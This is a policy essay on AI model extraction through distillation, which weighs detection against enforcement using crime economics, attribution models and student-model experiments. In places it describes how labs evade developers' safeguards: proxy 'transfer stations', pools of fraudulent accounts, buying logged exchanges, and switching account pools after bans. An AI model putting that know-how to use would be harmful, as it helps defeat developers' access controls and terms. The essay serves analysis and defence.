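# Why detecting AI model extraction without credible enforcement may not deter it

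## Model extraction, and the claim about detecting it

Model extraction is the copying of an AI model's abilities by sending it questions and collecting its answers. The copier never sees the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The usual method is distillation, training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In February 2026 three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, said that Chinese companies were covertly doing this to their models on a large scale. Developers can now often recognise such traffic and name the company behind it. Several policy analysts think detection changes little if the company faces no consequences, because what it copies is worth far more than the copying is likely to cost.

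### Teacher and student

Suppose a developer has a small model that is bad at arithmetic word problems. The developer sends ten thousand such problems to a stronger model, throws out the wrong answers, and trains the small model on the remaining problems and their worked answers. The small model gets better at word problems without anyone having to write the solutions by hand. Developers count this activity in exchanges, each made up of one request and its reply.

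*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes a real project much like this, from a 2024 Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

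The word "distillation" once had a narrower meaning. The RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture on how developers refine language models, traces that meaning to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015. Before each word, a language model computes a probability for every word it might write next. In the narrower sense of distillation, a student model learns to match all of the teacher model's probabilities. Suppose the teacher, completing "The capital of Australia is", gives Canberra 95% and Sydney 4%. The student minimises $-\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(v)$ over all candidate words $v$, and so also learns that Sydney is the next most likely answer. Someone who sees only the finished text gets "Canberra", and the sum reduces to a single term, $-\log p_{\text{student}}(\text{Canberra})$.

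Copying through a commercial service is usually of this poorer kind. Copiers value reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, partly because a trace restores some of the information that the answer alone leaves out. Copiers can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, which many people now call distillation too.

Distillation imitates a model without taking the model itself. The distiller doesn't break into the developer's systems to download anything, and Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) stresses in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the teacher stays a black box. A thief with the parameters could run the original at full performance the same day. A distiller still needs a decent model to start from, plus chips and engineers, and gets an approximation that works best in the areas where the distiller asked the most questions. The Institute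 for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes in *AI Distillation Attacks* that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned and do not always improve the student.

The difference matters for deterrence because a developer can change the value of what a distiller collects by changing the answers it sends out, but it can't change the value of a stolen file.

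### Ordinary and illicit distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). They also distil from each other's models. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the Olmo models he helped build learned from a mix of open and closed models, and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models relied on Chinese models for a large part of their training. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI, answered "Partly."

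Distillation itself is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. Lambert says developers have largely not enforced that restriction, and that before the recent Chinese cases he knew of only one prominent company whose accounts a developer had restricted.

Anthropic uses the phrase "illicit distillation" more narrowly. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines it as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorisation. A campaign is a sustained, coordinated effort by one organisation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, makes much the same distinction between "authorized" and "adversarial" distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

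The operators of a campaign usually break several rules at once. They open accounts under false identities, pay with stolen cards, or use someone else's login. They also evade regional limits and breach the clause on competing models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused any firm more than half owned by companies based there. An American start-up that quietly trained a rival on Claude's answers would breach the clause on competing models but perhaps no other rule. Lambert would therefore replace the term "distillation attack" with "jailbreaking" or "abuse", since the offence lies in how the labs gained access to the model and what they manipulated it into outputting.

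### How a lab gets access

A Chinese lab that cannot sign up for Claude can buy access through a transfer station, a grey-market proxy service that resells American models where their makers do not offer them. The station uses a server outside China to forward each customer's request as its own and pass back the reply. Zilan Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* described the trade in May 2026. Customers pay in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps, sometimes as little as a tenth of the official price.

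Merchants supply each station with accounts, foreign phone numbers and means of payment, and the station serves resellers and end users. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain. When a developer shuts down one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, so a replacement can appear within hours.

Most of those customers are not AI labs. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, whose traffic helps hide everyone else's. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with unrelated ones.

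A station can also keep a copy of every exchange that passes through it. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit lay in selling these logs, but she could not verify that operators sold them systematically, or to whom. Anthropic gives some evidence in its September report. It says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, and that another, MiniMax, set up its own proxy service through a shell company. This is one company's account of its adversaries, but if it is right, a developer that looks for suspicious queries would miss a lab that buys old logs, because the lab sends no queries of its own.

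### Detection, attribution, enforcement

Catching someone who copies a model takes three separate acts, and the party that can do the first two usually cannot do the third.

Detection means recognising that a set of requests belongs to an extraction campaign. A single request rarely shows this. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and lay out its complete reasoning, which any customer might send. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill, are hard to explain innocently. The developer sees the outputs being collected but not the training, which happens later on the copier's machines. Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that anyone who has a model's outputs can rearrange them into training data.

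Attribution means establishing which organisation is behind the campaign. Anthropic says it did this in February by correlating network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases by comparing findings with other companies that had seen the same actors. For Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the traffic fitted the company's published product plans. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have since accused six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

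Enforcement means imposing a penalty on the responsible organisation beyond the loss of its accounts. Governments have the main options. The US Commerce Department could put a lab on its Entity List, which would require exporters to get a licence, often refused, before supplying the lab. The Treasury could freeze the lab's assets and bar Americans from dealing with it. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), no lab had been put on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October 2026. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, but it applies to them because they are Chinese, whether or not they have copied anything.

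An ordinary business that depends on Claude has good reason to fear an account ban, but for a lab that was never a legitimate customer, a ban means only an interruption and the price of new accounts. Anthropic said in September that Alibaba was reaching Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic shut the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The banned accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which helped hide who was using them. Alibaba kept every exchange it had already collected, and it lost no service it was entitled to, since Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies.

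So a developer can become very good at detecting and attributing extraction and still pose no threat to those responsible. If the chance of a penalty after attribution is zero, the expected penalty stays at zero even when the odds of being caught rise from one in ten to near certainty.

### The incentive problem and its critics

Joe Khawam argued in *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (Just Security, 2026) that labs that copy models face "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost." Private defences limit the damage from a given campaign, but they impose no serious penalty on the organisation running it, so it has the same reasons to start another. Khawam wants the US government to impose that penalty through escalating sanctions. IAPS had reached a similar conclusion in its March memo: "Detection without credible enforcement is unlikely to alter adversary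 incentives."

Both infer this mainly from conduct. IAPS says the labs presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service and went ahead anyway. That is decent evidence that they thought the benefits of copying outweighed the downsides, but it doesn't show how large either was. Khawam concedes that outsiders can hardly tell how much any one campaign adds to a lab's models. The campaigns in the February disclosure took place before Anthropic had named the labs behind them, so we can't infer from them how a lab behaves once it has been named.

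Spelled out, the claim needs four things to be true. Copied outputs must be valuable. Campaigns must be cheap, counting accounts, usage fees and staff. Defences must leave both of those roughly alone. And a penalty, if one came, must be large and likely enough to change a lab's mind. The third seems the most exposed, because a defence that ruins the copied data would change the incentive without punishing anyone. Critics have attacked the others as well:

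- Defences can work by spoiling the harvest: NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to alter their answers to suspected copiers so as to "attenuate the payoffs", and a source told Reuters, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), that better safeguards had helped to delay the next flagship model from the Chinese lab Z.ai.
- Copying may matter less than Washington believes, so that ending it would, in Fedasiuk's judgement, slow Chinese progress without stopping it.
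- Penalties may fail, because the grey market is profitable enough to adjust to anything short of an outright ban, as Tom Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects.
- Success may backfire, since labs that lose the crutch of distillation might learn the techniques they need to take the lead, a possibility Interconnects credits to the investor Kevin Xu.
- Sanctions may cost more than they save if Beijing retaliates by restricting exports of critical minerals, a risk that Khawam himself raises.
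- Chip export controls may be the stronger lever, as Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, argued in May.

Experiments can test the first of these objections fairly directly. A researcher trains a student model on a teacher's answers, measures how much it improves, and repeats the test with answers that a defence has altered or shortened. Khawam's position is stronger if most of the improvement remains, and the agencies' advice looks better if most of it disappears. Judging whether extraction is still worthwhile also requires an estimate of its cost. A rough estimate can be useful, because a campaign that returns a hundred times its cost would stay attractive even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten.

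Records of actual extraction campaigns show how labs behave, which experiments cannot, but they come from the developers under attack and include only the traffic those developers noticed. A fall in detected requests might mean that a lab gave up, hid its requests better, or started buying logs. The lab might also have left a well-guarded model for a weaker one and continued copying.

The accused labs' behaviour after governments and developers named them is the nearest thing to a direct test of exposure without punishment, though access to chips also tightened over the same months, which makes the effect of exposure hard to isolate. Legal analysis shows whether officials could carry out the penalties they threaten, and a threat they cannot carry out does little to deter. Evidence on the effect of actual penalties has to come from research on crime and from older cases of commercial theft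 in which some offenders were punished and others were not. How far that evidence applies depends on whether a state-favoured company beyond the reach of American courts weighs its risks as those offenders did.

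## What deterrence theory says about detection without punishment

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of Gary Becker's 1968 article, sets out the standard economic model of crime. The model assumes that people offend when they expect to gain more from crime than from other uses of their time and resources. In this account, criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, and need not have unusual motives. The model's assumption applies to a company with a budget and a product plan at least as well as to a burglar.

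### When copying pays

In Becker's notation $p$ is the probability of conviction and $f$ is the punishment. Only convicted offenders pay, so his $p$ covers both catching people and penalising them. For model extraction it helps to split these up, because a developer does the catching and a government would have to do the penalising. Let $p$ be the chance that the developer detects a campaign, and $q$ the chance that a penalty follows once it has. A low $q$ can mean that nobody can name the lab, or that everybody can and no government acts. $F$ is the size of the penalty and $c$ is the direct cost of the campaign. $G$ is the gain from copying compared with the lab's best alternative, such as paying people to write training data. A lab that cares only about average outcomes will hold off when

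$$p \times q \times F > G - c.$$

Suppose copying a model is worth $100 million to a lab and costs $10 million, and the penalty is $500 million. These round numbers illustrate the formula and aren't estimates of any real campaign. Before any penalty, the lab would make $90 million.

| Chance of detection ($p$) | Chance of a penalty once detected ($q$) | Expected penalty | What copying is worth to the lab |
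|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | $0 | $90 million |
| 95% | 0% | $0 | $90 million |
| 95% | 5% | about $24 million | about $66 million |
| 50% | 30% | $75 million | $15 million |
| 95% | 30% | about $143 million | a loss of about $53 million |

If no penalty ever follows, even near-perfect detection doesn't change the lab's calculation. A 5% chance of a penalty helps a little, but to deter the lab at those odds, the government would have to raise the penalty from $500 million to about $1,895 million. Alternatively, it could keep the penalty at $500 million and raise the chance of imposing it to about 19%.

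The last two rows show why detection is still worth having. If penalties follow 30% of the time, better detection turns copying from profitable to unprofitable. Each extra percentage point of detection adds $qF/100$ to the expected penalty, which is $1.5 million when $q$ is 30%, $250,000 when it is 5%, and nothing when it is zero. So developers' existing detection systems become more valuable once a government starts punishing labs, and improving those systems deters little until then.

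In Becker's model, a rise in legal income also reduces offending, because the offence has to beat a better alternative. Neither side of the distillation debate discusses this much. For a lab, the better alternative could be a licence to train on a developer's outputs, or cheap training data from another source. Either would lower $G$ without detection or punishment.

### Spoiling the harvest

So far, labs caught extracting a model have kept everything they collected. A developer that detects a campaign can close the accounts, shorten the answers or quietly make them worse. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, in which the offender gives up because the offence no longer works. Deterrence by punishment leaves the offence as rewarding as before but adds a penalty afterwards.

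Let $s$ be the share of the campaign's value that the developer manages to take away, averaged over all campaigns, including the ones it misses. With no penalty at all, copying stops paying when

$$(1-s)\,G \le c.$$

In the example that happens at $s = 0.9$, where the lab spends $10 million and gets $10 million worth of data. This is the main exception to the claim that detection changes little by itself. Suppose a developer can make the whole harvest worthless whenever it detects a campaign. At a 50% detection rate the lab still expects $50 million of value for its $10 million, but at 95% it expects $5 million, which is less than it spent. The same improvement in detection made no difference in the first two rows of the table.

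Denial and punishment can also be combined. If the lab faces the $24 million expected penalty from the third row, the developer only has to take away about 66% of the value.

Ninety percent is a demanding target, because a developer that catches fewer than nine in ten campaigns can't reach it in the example even if it ruins every one it catches. The formula also overstates the effect of closing accounts, because it includes the lab's full $10 million cost however early the developer interrupts the campaign. A lab that pays per answer stops paying when the answers stop. If the developer shuts it out a tenth of the way through, the lab may have spent $1 million on data worth $10 million, so the campaign is smaller but still profitable. The ban then hurts the lab only by wasting the money and time it put into accounts, proxies and staff.

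The lab can also try again. If each attempt costs the full $10 million and the developer takes away 80% of its value, the lab still gets $20 million worth of material each time. Five attempts that each collect different material would give it the whole $100 million for $50 million. Alibaba restarted in this way, at far lower cost, when it moved from one pool of fraudulent Claude accounts to the next.

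Degraded answers avoid much of this. The lab keeps paying the normal rate and may not discover that the answers were worth little until it has trained on them. But $s$ measures value, not the number of answers blocked, so a lab that loses half its answers has not necessarily lost half the benefit. The remaining half might teach the student most of what it would have learned from the full set.

### Certainty and severity

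Criminologists object to this emphasis on punishment. The US National Institute of Justice, in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment." Becker quotes a similar remark from 1965 that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." If that holds for AI labs, a developer that catches nearly every extraction campaign should already have achieved most of the deterrence it can.

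The Institute was summarising a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. In *Deterrence*, a later chapter that restates the review, Nagin says the evidence favours the certainty of apprehension over the severity of punishment as a deterrent. He defines the certainty of punishment as the product of four probabilities: apprehension, prosecution given apprehension, conviction given prosecution, and a sanction given conviction. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first of these, and it comes mostly from places where courts and prisons carry on as usual. Researchers haven't studied what happens when the police get better at catching people but then let all of them go.

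Nagin's review describes a randomised trial in which David Weisburd and colleagues tested ways to get people to pay court-ordered fines. An imminent threat of jail worked very well, even when the jail term would be short, and they called this effect "the miracle of the cells." Nagin points out that they didn't call it the miracle of certainty, and concludes that certainty deters people only if it leads to something unpleasant. The consequence can be well short of draconian, as long as it is unpleasant enough.

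Nagin thinks the deterrent effect of punishment flattens out as punishment grows. Virginia's longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on gun homicide, and the threat of a very long third-strike sentence in California lowered arrests by about 20% among the people exposed to it. The fine experiment suggests that short punishments deter a great deal. Added punishment has the most effect on a lab that now faces none, so a modest penalty that is reliably imposed could deter it more than doubling a maximum that nobody imposes.

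The certainty principle refers to the likelihood of punishment, not of detection alone. Tom Tyler, writing for NSI (2024), ranks the likelihood of punishment as the feature of a threat that most affects behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. In the inequality above, that likelihood is $p \times q$, so it is zero for a lab that developers always catch but governments never punish.

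Nagin is less sure than Tyler about the effect of swift punishment. He notes that people who owe a fine would always rather pay later, but someone facing prison may prefer to get it over with. With export restrictions, delay seems likely to help the offender. Khawam writes in Just Security that Chinese firms have adapted to American chip controls by stockpiling and using front companies, among other methods, and that some restricted companies set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A penalty that seems likely to cost a lab $500 million when the government announces it may cost much less by the time it takes effect.

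Becker offers another explanation for why certainty might matter more than severity. A 10% chance of a $500 million penalty and a 50% chance of a $100 million penalty both average $50 million. An offender who dislikes risk will fear the 10% chance of the larger penalty more, while one who likes risk will prefer it. Becker concludes that if offenders respond more to probability than to severity, they must like risk. He cites studies of seven felonies across US states that suggest offenders do respond more to probability. Nagin warns that the state-by-state studies of the 1960s and 1970s had serious flaws, including that they could not separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment.

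AI labs could differ in how much a severe but unlikely penalty deters them. An established company with profitable businesses may be cautious about even a small chance of losing access to American technology, while a start-up that expects to fail unless its next model succeeds may not care. A Florida study found almost no drop in offending at the age when young people first face adult courts, but a company with lawyers is more likely than an eighteen-year-old to notice that a penalty has doubled. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a corporate board would react, and severity may matter more to labs than it does in street crime.

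The criminologists' objection has some force, partly because getting caught can do harm by itself. An arrest can bring disapproval from family and friends and a loss of social and economic standing, whatever a court later decides. Nagin thinks these informal penalties may far outweigh the formal ones. Publicly naming a lab could hurt it in a similar way if foreign customers, investors or research partners pull back. In the worked example, a lab that developers name 95% of the time would stop copying only if being named cost it about $95 million. A loss that large is possible for a company that sells widely abroad, but hard to imagine for one whose customers don't care that it was named.

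The other reason is that police prevent many crimes without arresting anyone. Nagin calls this their sentinel role and believes it is the main way policing deters. In a Minneapolis experiment, police roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen crime hot spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. A burglar who sees an officer on the corner expects to fail, so the effect is close to denial. A system that blocks suspicious requests as they arrive works in much the same way. Most studies of hot-spot policing found no significant displacement of crime to nearby streets, but a copier can switch accounts more easily than a burglar can move to another street.

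### Threats that someone would carry out

A government could respond by announcing a very large penalty, but the announcement has an effect only if labs believe it. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, credit Thomas Schelling's 1960 work with explaining the logic of deterrence and the importance of commitment. Commitment is difficult here because the government decides whether to punish a lab only after the lab has copied the model. Punishment won't undo the copying, and its drawbacks begin at once, while any benefit comes later, if this lab and others decide not to copy models. A government that considers only the current case will often choose not to punish. Labs can predict this, so they treat the threat as empty, and $q$ is close to zero however large $F$ may be.

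Becker compares how much society loses from each form of punishment with how much the offender loses. A fine costs society almost nothing, because the money just moves from one party to another. Prison causes society a greater loss than it causes the prisoner, because taxpayers also have to pay for the guards and buildings. Sanctions on a Chinese AI lab are more like prison than a fine, because they disrupt American and allied companies that do business with the lab, and Beijing may retaliate by restricting mineral exports.

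Suppose a $500 million penalty on a lab would cost the United States $400 million, and each campaign does $100 million of damage. Punishing the lab breaks even only if it prevents four more campaigns. A government that expects it to prevent two has a sensible reason not to punish. Becker asks how many offenders should go unpunished, and in his model the answer is often more than zero. He was thinking of societies where catching offenders is expensive and fining them is cheap. AI developers are in nearly the opposite position, because they have already paid for detection and punishment is expensive.

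The usual remedy is to take the decision away from whoever will be tempted to back down. Baliga and colleagues give military examples in which governments publish a doctrine and penalise commanders who depart from it, or authorise officers to retaliate without asking first. A comparable law on distillation might require the Commerce Department to list any lab found to have run a campaign above a certain size. This would make the threat more believable, but presidents tend to resist such laws because they could no longer trade the listing away in negotiations with Beijing.

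Bluffing might sometimes work. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, model a defender who can't be sure who attacked but can send signals about its ability to retaliate. In some of the equilibria they find, the signals deter an attacker. But the doubt in their model is mostly about the defender's capability. Washington clearly can sanction a lab, so the doubt is about whether it will, and further reminders of its power to do so seem unlikely to settle that.

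A threat also has to include a believable promise to withhold or lift the penalty if the lab complies. A lab that expects to be penalized whatever it does gains nothing by complying. Khawam wants each step of his sanctions plan to have clear conditions for reversal, such as a verifiable commitment to end distillation campaigns and dismantle the fraudulent accounts. Compliance could be hard to verify if the lab can switch to buying old logs.

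### Something left to lose

The $F$ in the inequality is the penalty a lab faces if it copies minus the penalty it would face anyway. Economists call the effect of this difference marginal deterrence. The classic example is a country that hangs people for robbery. A robber there may as well kill the witness, because the punishment for murder is no worse.

Suppose a lab thinks there is an 80% chance that Washington will put it on the Entity List for reasons unconnected with copying. Copying can then affect whether it is listed only in the remaining 20% of cases, so the expected penalty for copying falls from $24 million to about $5 million. At 100%, the threat of listing doesn't deter copying at all. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has been on the Entity List since January 2025 over military modernisation, so threatening to list it for distillation would not deter it. The Commerce Department's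 November 2026 rule on overseas data centres has the same weakness as a deterrent to copying, because it also covers labs that have copied nothing.

The same reasoning applies to the size of a campaign. If the penalty for ten million exchanges is the same as for ten thousand, a lab that has decided to copy a model has no reason to stop early. A penalty that rose with the number of exchanges would give it a reason, and the developer could use its logs to count the exchanges, at least those it detected.

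Marginal deterrence is the best argument for escalating slowly. Khawam would start with the Entity List, move to narrower financial measures, and reserve full blocking sanctions for labs that continue extracting models. He argues that going straight to blocking sanctions would use up the leverage of escalating in steps. The argument is sound as long as labs believe the later steps will follow. If they expect the government to stop after the first, the remaining penalties add nothing to the threat.

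### When rivals copy too

Becker's offender decides alone. AI labs compete with each other, and what a lab gains by copying depends on what its rivals do.

With the numbers used earlier, a lab whose rival abstains gains $100 million by copying, or $90 million after costs. Suppose that if the rival copies, the lab would lose $60 million in business by abstaining but gain $50 million, before costs, by copying too. Copying would then leave it $110 million better off than abstaining, or $100 million after costs. The rival's copying therefore gives the lab a stronger incentive to copy, even though the lab would earn less from it.

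An expected penalty of $95 million can then lead to two outcomes, depending on what the labs expect of each other. If each expects the other to abstain, both abstain, because the penalty exceeds the $90 million gain from copying. If each expects the other to copy, both copy, because the gain from copying rather than abstaining is now $100 million. Each then ends up $55 million worse off than at the start, but abstaining alone would have left it $60 million worse off.

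Enforcers therefore have trouble deterring labs one at a time. A lab sanctioned alone still faces rivals who copy, which strengthens its own reasons for copying. Publicity may also encourage copying. When US agencies named six Chinese companies and imposed no penalty, they told every other lab in China that copying was common among its competitors and had so far gone unpunished. Nobody has shown that this encouraged any lab to copy, but the model gives a reason to expect it.

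$G$ can also fall as more labs copy the same model, because their products may become so alike that none of them can charge much for what it learned. The pressure to copy is strongest where labs compete for a lead over one another and weakest where they would all be giving away similar models.

### Better detection can weaken a threat

In practice, investigators often have a suspect but aren't certain. Baliga and colleagues modeled this situation with cyberattacks in mind. Their model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to use it. The defender then receives an imperfect signal of whether an attack took place and who was responsible. The signal can miss an attack, indicate one that never happened, or point to the wrong party.

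Retaliating against the guilty party gives the defender a benefit of $y$, while retaliating against an innocent one gives it $y - 1$. So the defender retaliates only if $y$ is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. If $y$ is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75% sure that the suspect is guilty.

The attackers know how good the defender's information is. An attacker measures what he gains from an attack against the harm that retaliation would do him, and attacks if the result is greater than

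$$x_i^* = \sum_s \left(\pi_i^s - \pi_0^s\right) r_i^s.$$

Here $\pi_i^s$ is the probability that the defender sees signal $s$ if attacker $i$ has attacked, $\pi_0^s$ is the probability that it sees $s$ if nobody has, and $r_i^s$ is the probability that it retaliates against $i$ after seeing $s$. The sum is the *extra* chance of retaliation from attacking. It corresponds to $p \times q$ in the earlier inequality, minus the chance that the defender would have punished the attacker by mistake anyway.

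Wolitzky told MIT News that "imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral." Attackers in this model can hide behind each other. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every alarm and suspects the others less, so the others attack more too.

Some improvements in information always help the defender, such as fewer false alarms or detecting more attacks when the culprit is identifiable. Others can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and needs to be 75% sure before it retaliates. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. When it sees signs that point to Israel, it can be about 76% sure, just enough to act. Signs that point to Saudi Arabia are unmistakable. When they have the chance to attack, Israel does so 80% of the time and Saudi Arabia 50%.

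Then Iran's sensors improve and pick up every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Signs pointing to Saudi Arabia are now correct only about 38% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating after them. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, signs pointing to Israel also become less reliable. Iran's confidence that they come from Israel falls to about 62%, and it stops retaliating after those too. Both countries then always attack and Iran never responds, although it detects more attacks than before.

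The other kind of backfire can happen with only one attacker. Suppose the United States is willing to retaliate after attacks that come from North Korean servers, and then learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. Finding the snippet confirms that North Korea was responsible, but when it is missing, officials become less sure and retaliate less often. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of retaliation after an attack from North Korean servers without the snippet falls from two-thirds to one-third, and the probability of an attack rises from a quarter to a third.

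Detecting more distillation campaigns could make accusations less certain, because several labs may buy access through the same transfer station. A developer might get better at spotting the station's traffic without being able to tell which lab is behind which requests. Officials who have seen evidence as specific as the staff profiles in Moonshot's case may also hesitate over a case that lacks it.

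These results don't describe the present situation, because the model assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty. Baliga and colleagues say they set aside the older question of whether threats are credible. The claim about model extraction corresponds to the case where the defender never retaliates. Every $r_i^s$ in the formula is then zero, so the sum is too. Anyone with something to gain attacks, and changing the quality of detection has no effect.

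The results would start to apply if Washington began to punish labs regularly, if mistaken penalties had serious enough consequences to make officials cautious, and if several labs were plausible suspects in each case. Even then, the model assumes that an attacker's payoff doesn't depend on whether the others attack, which is clearly false for competing AI labs.

If penalties did become routine, the model implies that a defender that commits to a policy in advance should punish more heavily after clear evidence than one that doesn't, but sometimes less after weak evidence. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either a strong signal or a worthless one. With a commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the worthless one, which is just enough to stop the less determined kind of attacker. The defender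 should also concentrate on attackers it can influence, who may not be the most aggressive. For distillation, that might mean focusing on a lab with large foreign sales before a lab that copies the most.

Another result complicates the case for gradual escalation. Giving the defender a new, harsher weapon always strengthens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because the defender is tempted to use the milder one whenever it has doubts. A public advisory naming the guilty labs could weaken deterrence in this way if officials issued it in cases where they would otherwise have imposed sanctions, but not if they would otherwise have done nothing.

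The danger of detecting extraction without identifying who is behind it applies only to deterrence by punishment. A developer can block or degrade suspicious traffic without knowing who sent it, so detecting more anonymous campaigns improves deterrence by denial, as long as the developer doesn't degrade the answers of too many honest customers.

### Blame that does not hurt

The other formal model centres on the credibility problem. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a "blame game" in which an attacker decides whether to attack and the victim decides whether to blame it publicly. "Blame" includes any response that accompanies the accusation. Some attackers are vulnerable to blame, for example because they are open to counterattack or in a delicate diplomatic position. An attacker that is not vulnerable keeps its whole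 gain whether or not the victim blames it, and blaming it leaves the victim worse off, because an accusation without consequences makes the victim look weak.

The victim may or may not know which type of attacker it faces. Keeping quiet also harms the victim, mostly through public anger, and the harm is greater when everyone can see that the victim knows who did it.

A vulnerable attacker facing a confident victim attacks only if the gain exceeds the loss from being blamed. If the victim lacks confidence, the attacker has to guess how much the victim knows. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 500, it attacks only if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the victim knows enough to make the blame stick. Better attribution can deter this attacker by raising its estimate of that chance. An attacker that is not vulnerable always attacks, however much the victim improves its attribution.

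The examples are mostly of victims who knew who was responsible but did not say so publicly. After Israel destroyed a nuclear site that Syria was still building, the Syrian government at first would not admit that anyone had attacked it. When China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan to force the release of a detained fishing captain, Japan did not accuse it directly. Edwards and colleagues think both victims knew they had no good response and that an accusation would only have drawn attention to this.

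American developers and agencies, by contrast, have made public accusations, which the model also accounts for. A victim who knows that blame won't hurt the attacker will still assign it if staying silent would do the victim more harm. Customers, investors and legislators expect developers to speak up when they find someone copying their AI models. Frequent public accusations are therefore not evidence that accusations deter, since the model also predicts them when victims can't stop the attacks but would be worse off keeping quiet.

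How well the model fits depends on how vulnerable each lab is. A lab comes close to the invulnerable type if it sells mainly in China, has its government's support, and can get chips without American permission. It is more vulnerable if it needs foreign customers, American investors or overseas data centres. Dependence on Nvidia chips makes a lab vulnerable only if the United States is prepared to cut off its supply for copying. Edwards and colleagues treat vulnerability as fixed before the game starts, but a government can change it by passing a law, as can a lab by moving its business.

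The model by Edwards and colleagues is too pessimistic about deterrence by denial. It assumes that attacks cost nothing, so even a tiny gain makes one worthwhile, and they conclude that stronger defences will not change the behaviour of an attacker that is not vulnerable to blame. But model extraction costs money. If it cost $10 million, even a lab that blame could not hurt would give up once defences reduced the value of what it could extract below that amount.

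## Experiments on what copied outputs are worth and how far defences reduce it

Without a penalty, a lab's decision to copy depends on its gain $G$, the campaign's cost, and the share $s$ of the gain that the developer can take away. In the earlier example, the developer had to take away 90% of the gain before copying became unprofitable. Nobody outside the labs can measure $G$ or $s$ in dollars, but experiments on student models provide indirect evidence about both.

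### What a student gains

People have been training small open models on the outputs of commercial ones since 2023. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) cites the early projects Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM as evidence that small models can gain substantial abilities this way.

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion parameters, on answers from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

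| What the student trained on | GSM8K score | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | about 1% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked answers from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Worked answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked answers from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Seeing the working accounted for almost all of the gain on GSM8K but added between one and five points on MATH, where most of the gain came from the final answers.

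The commercial teachers did no better than a free one, though. In Allouah and colleagues' main experiments, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model that anyone can download, and the same student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. The student's size probably limited its scores. It may also have had some of the ability already and needed examples to bring it out. A lab would have no reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts for gains it could get from a free model. The experiment shows that worked answers can teach far more than final answers alone, but it doesn't show what the best commercial models add to a student that is already good.

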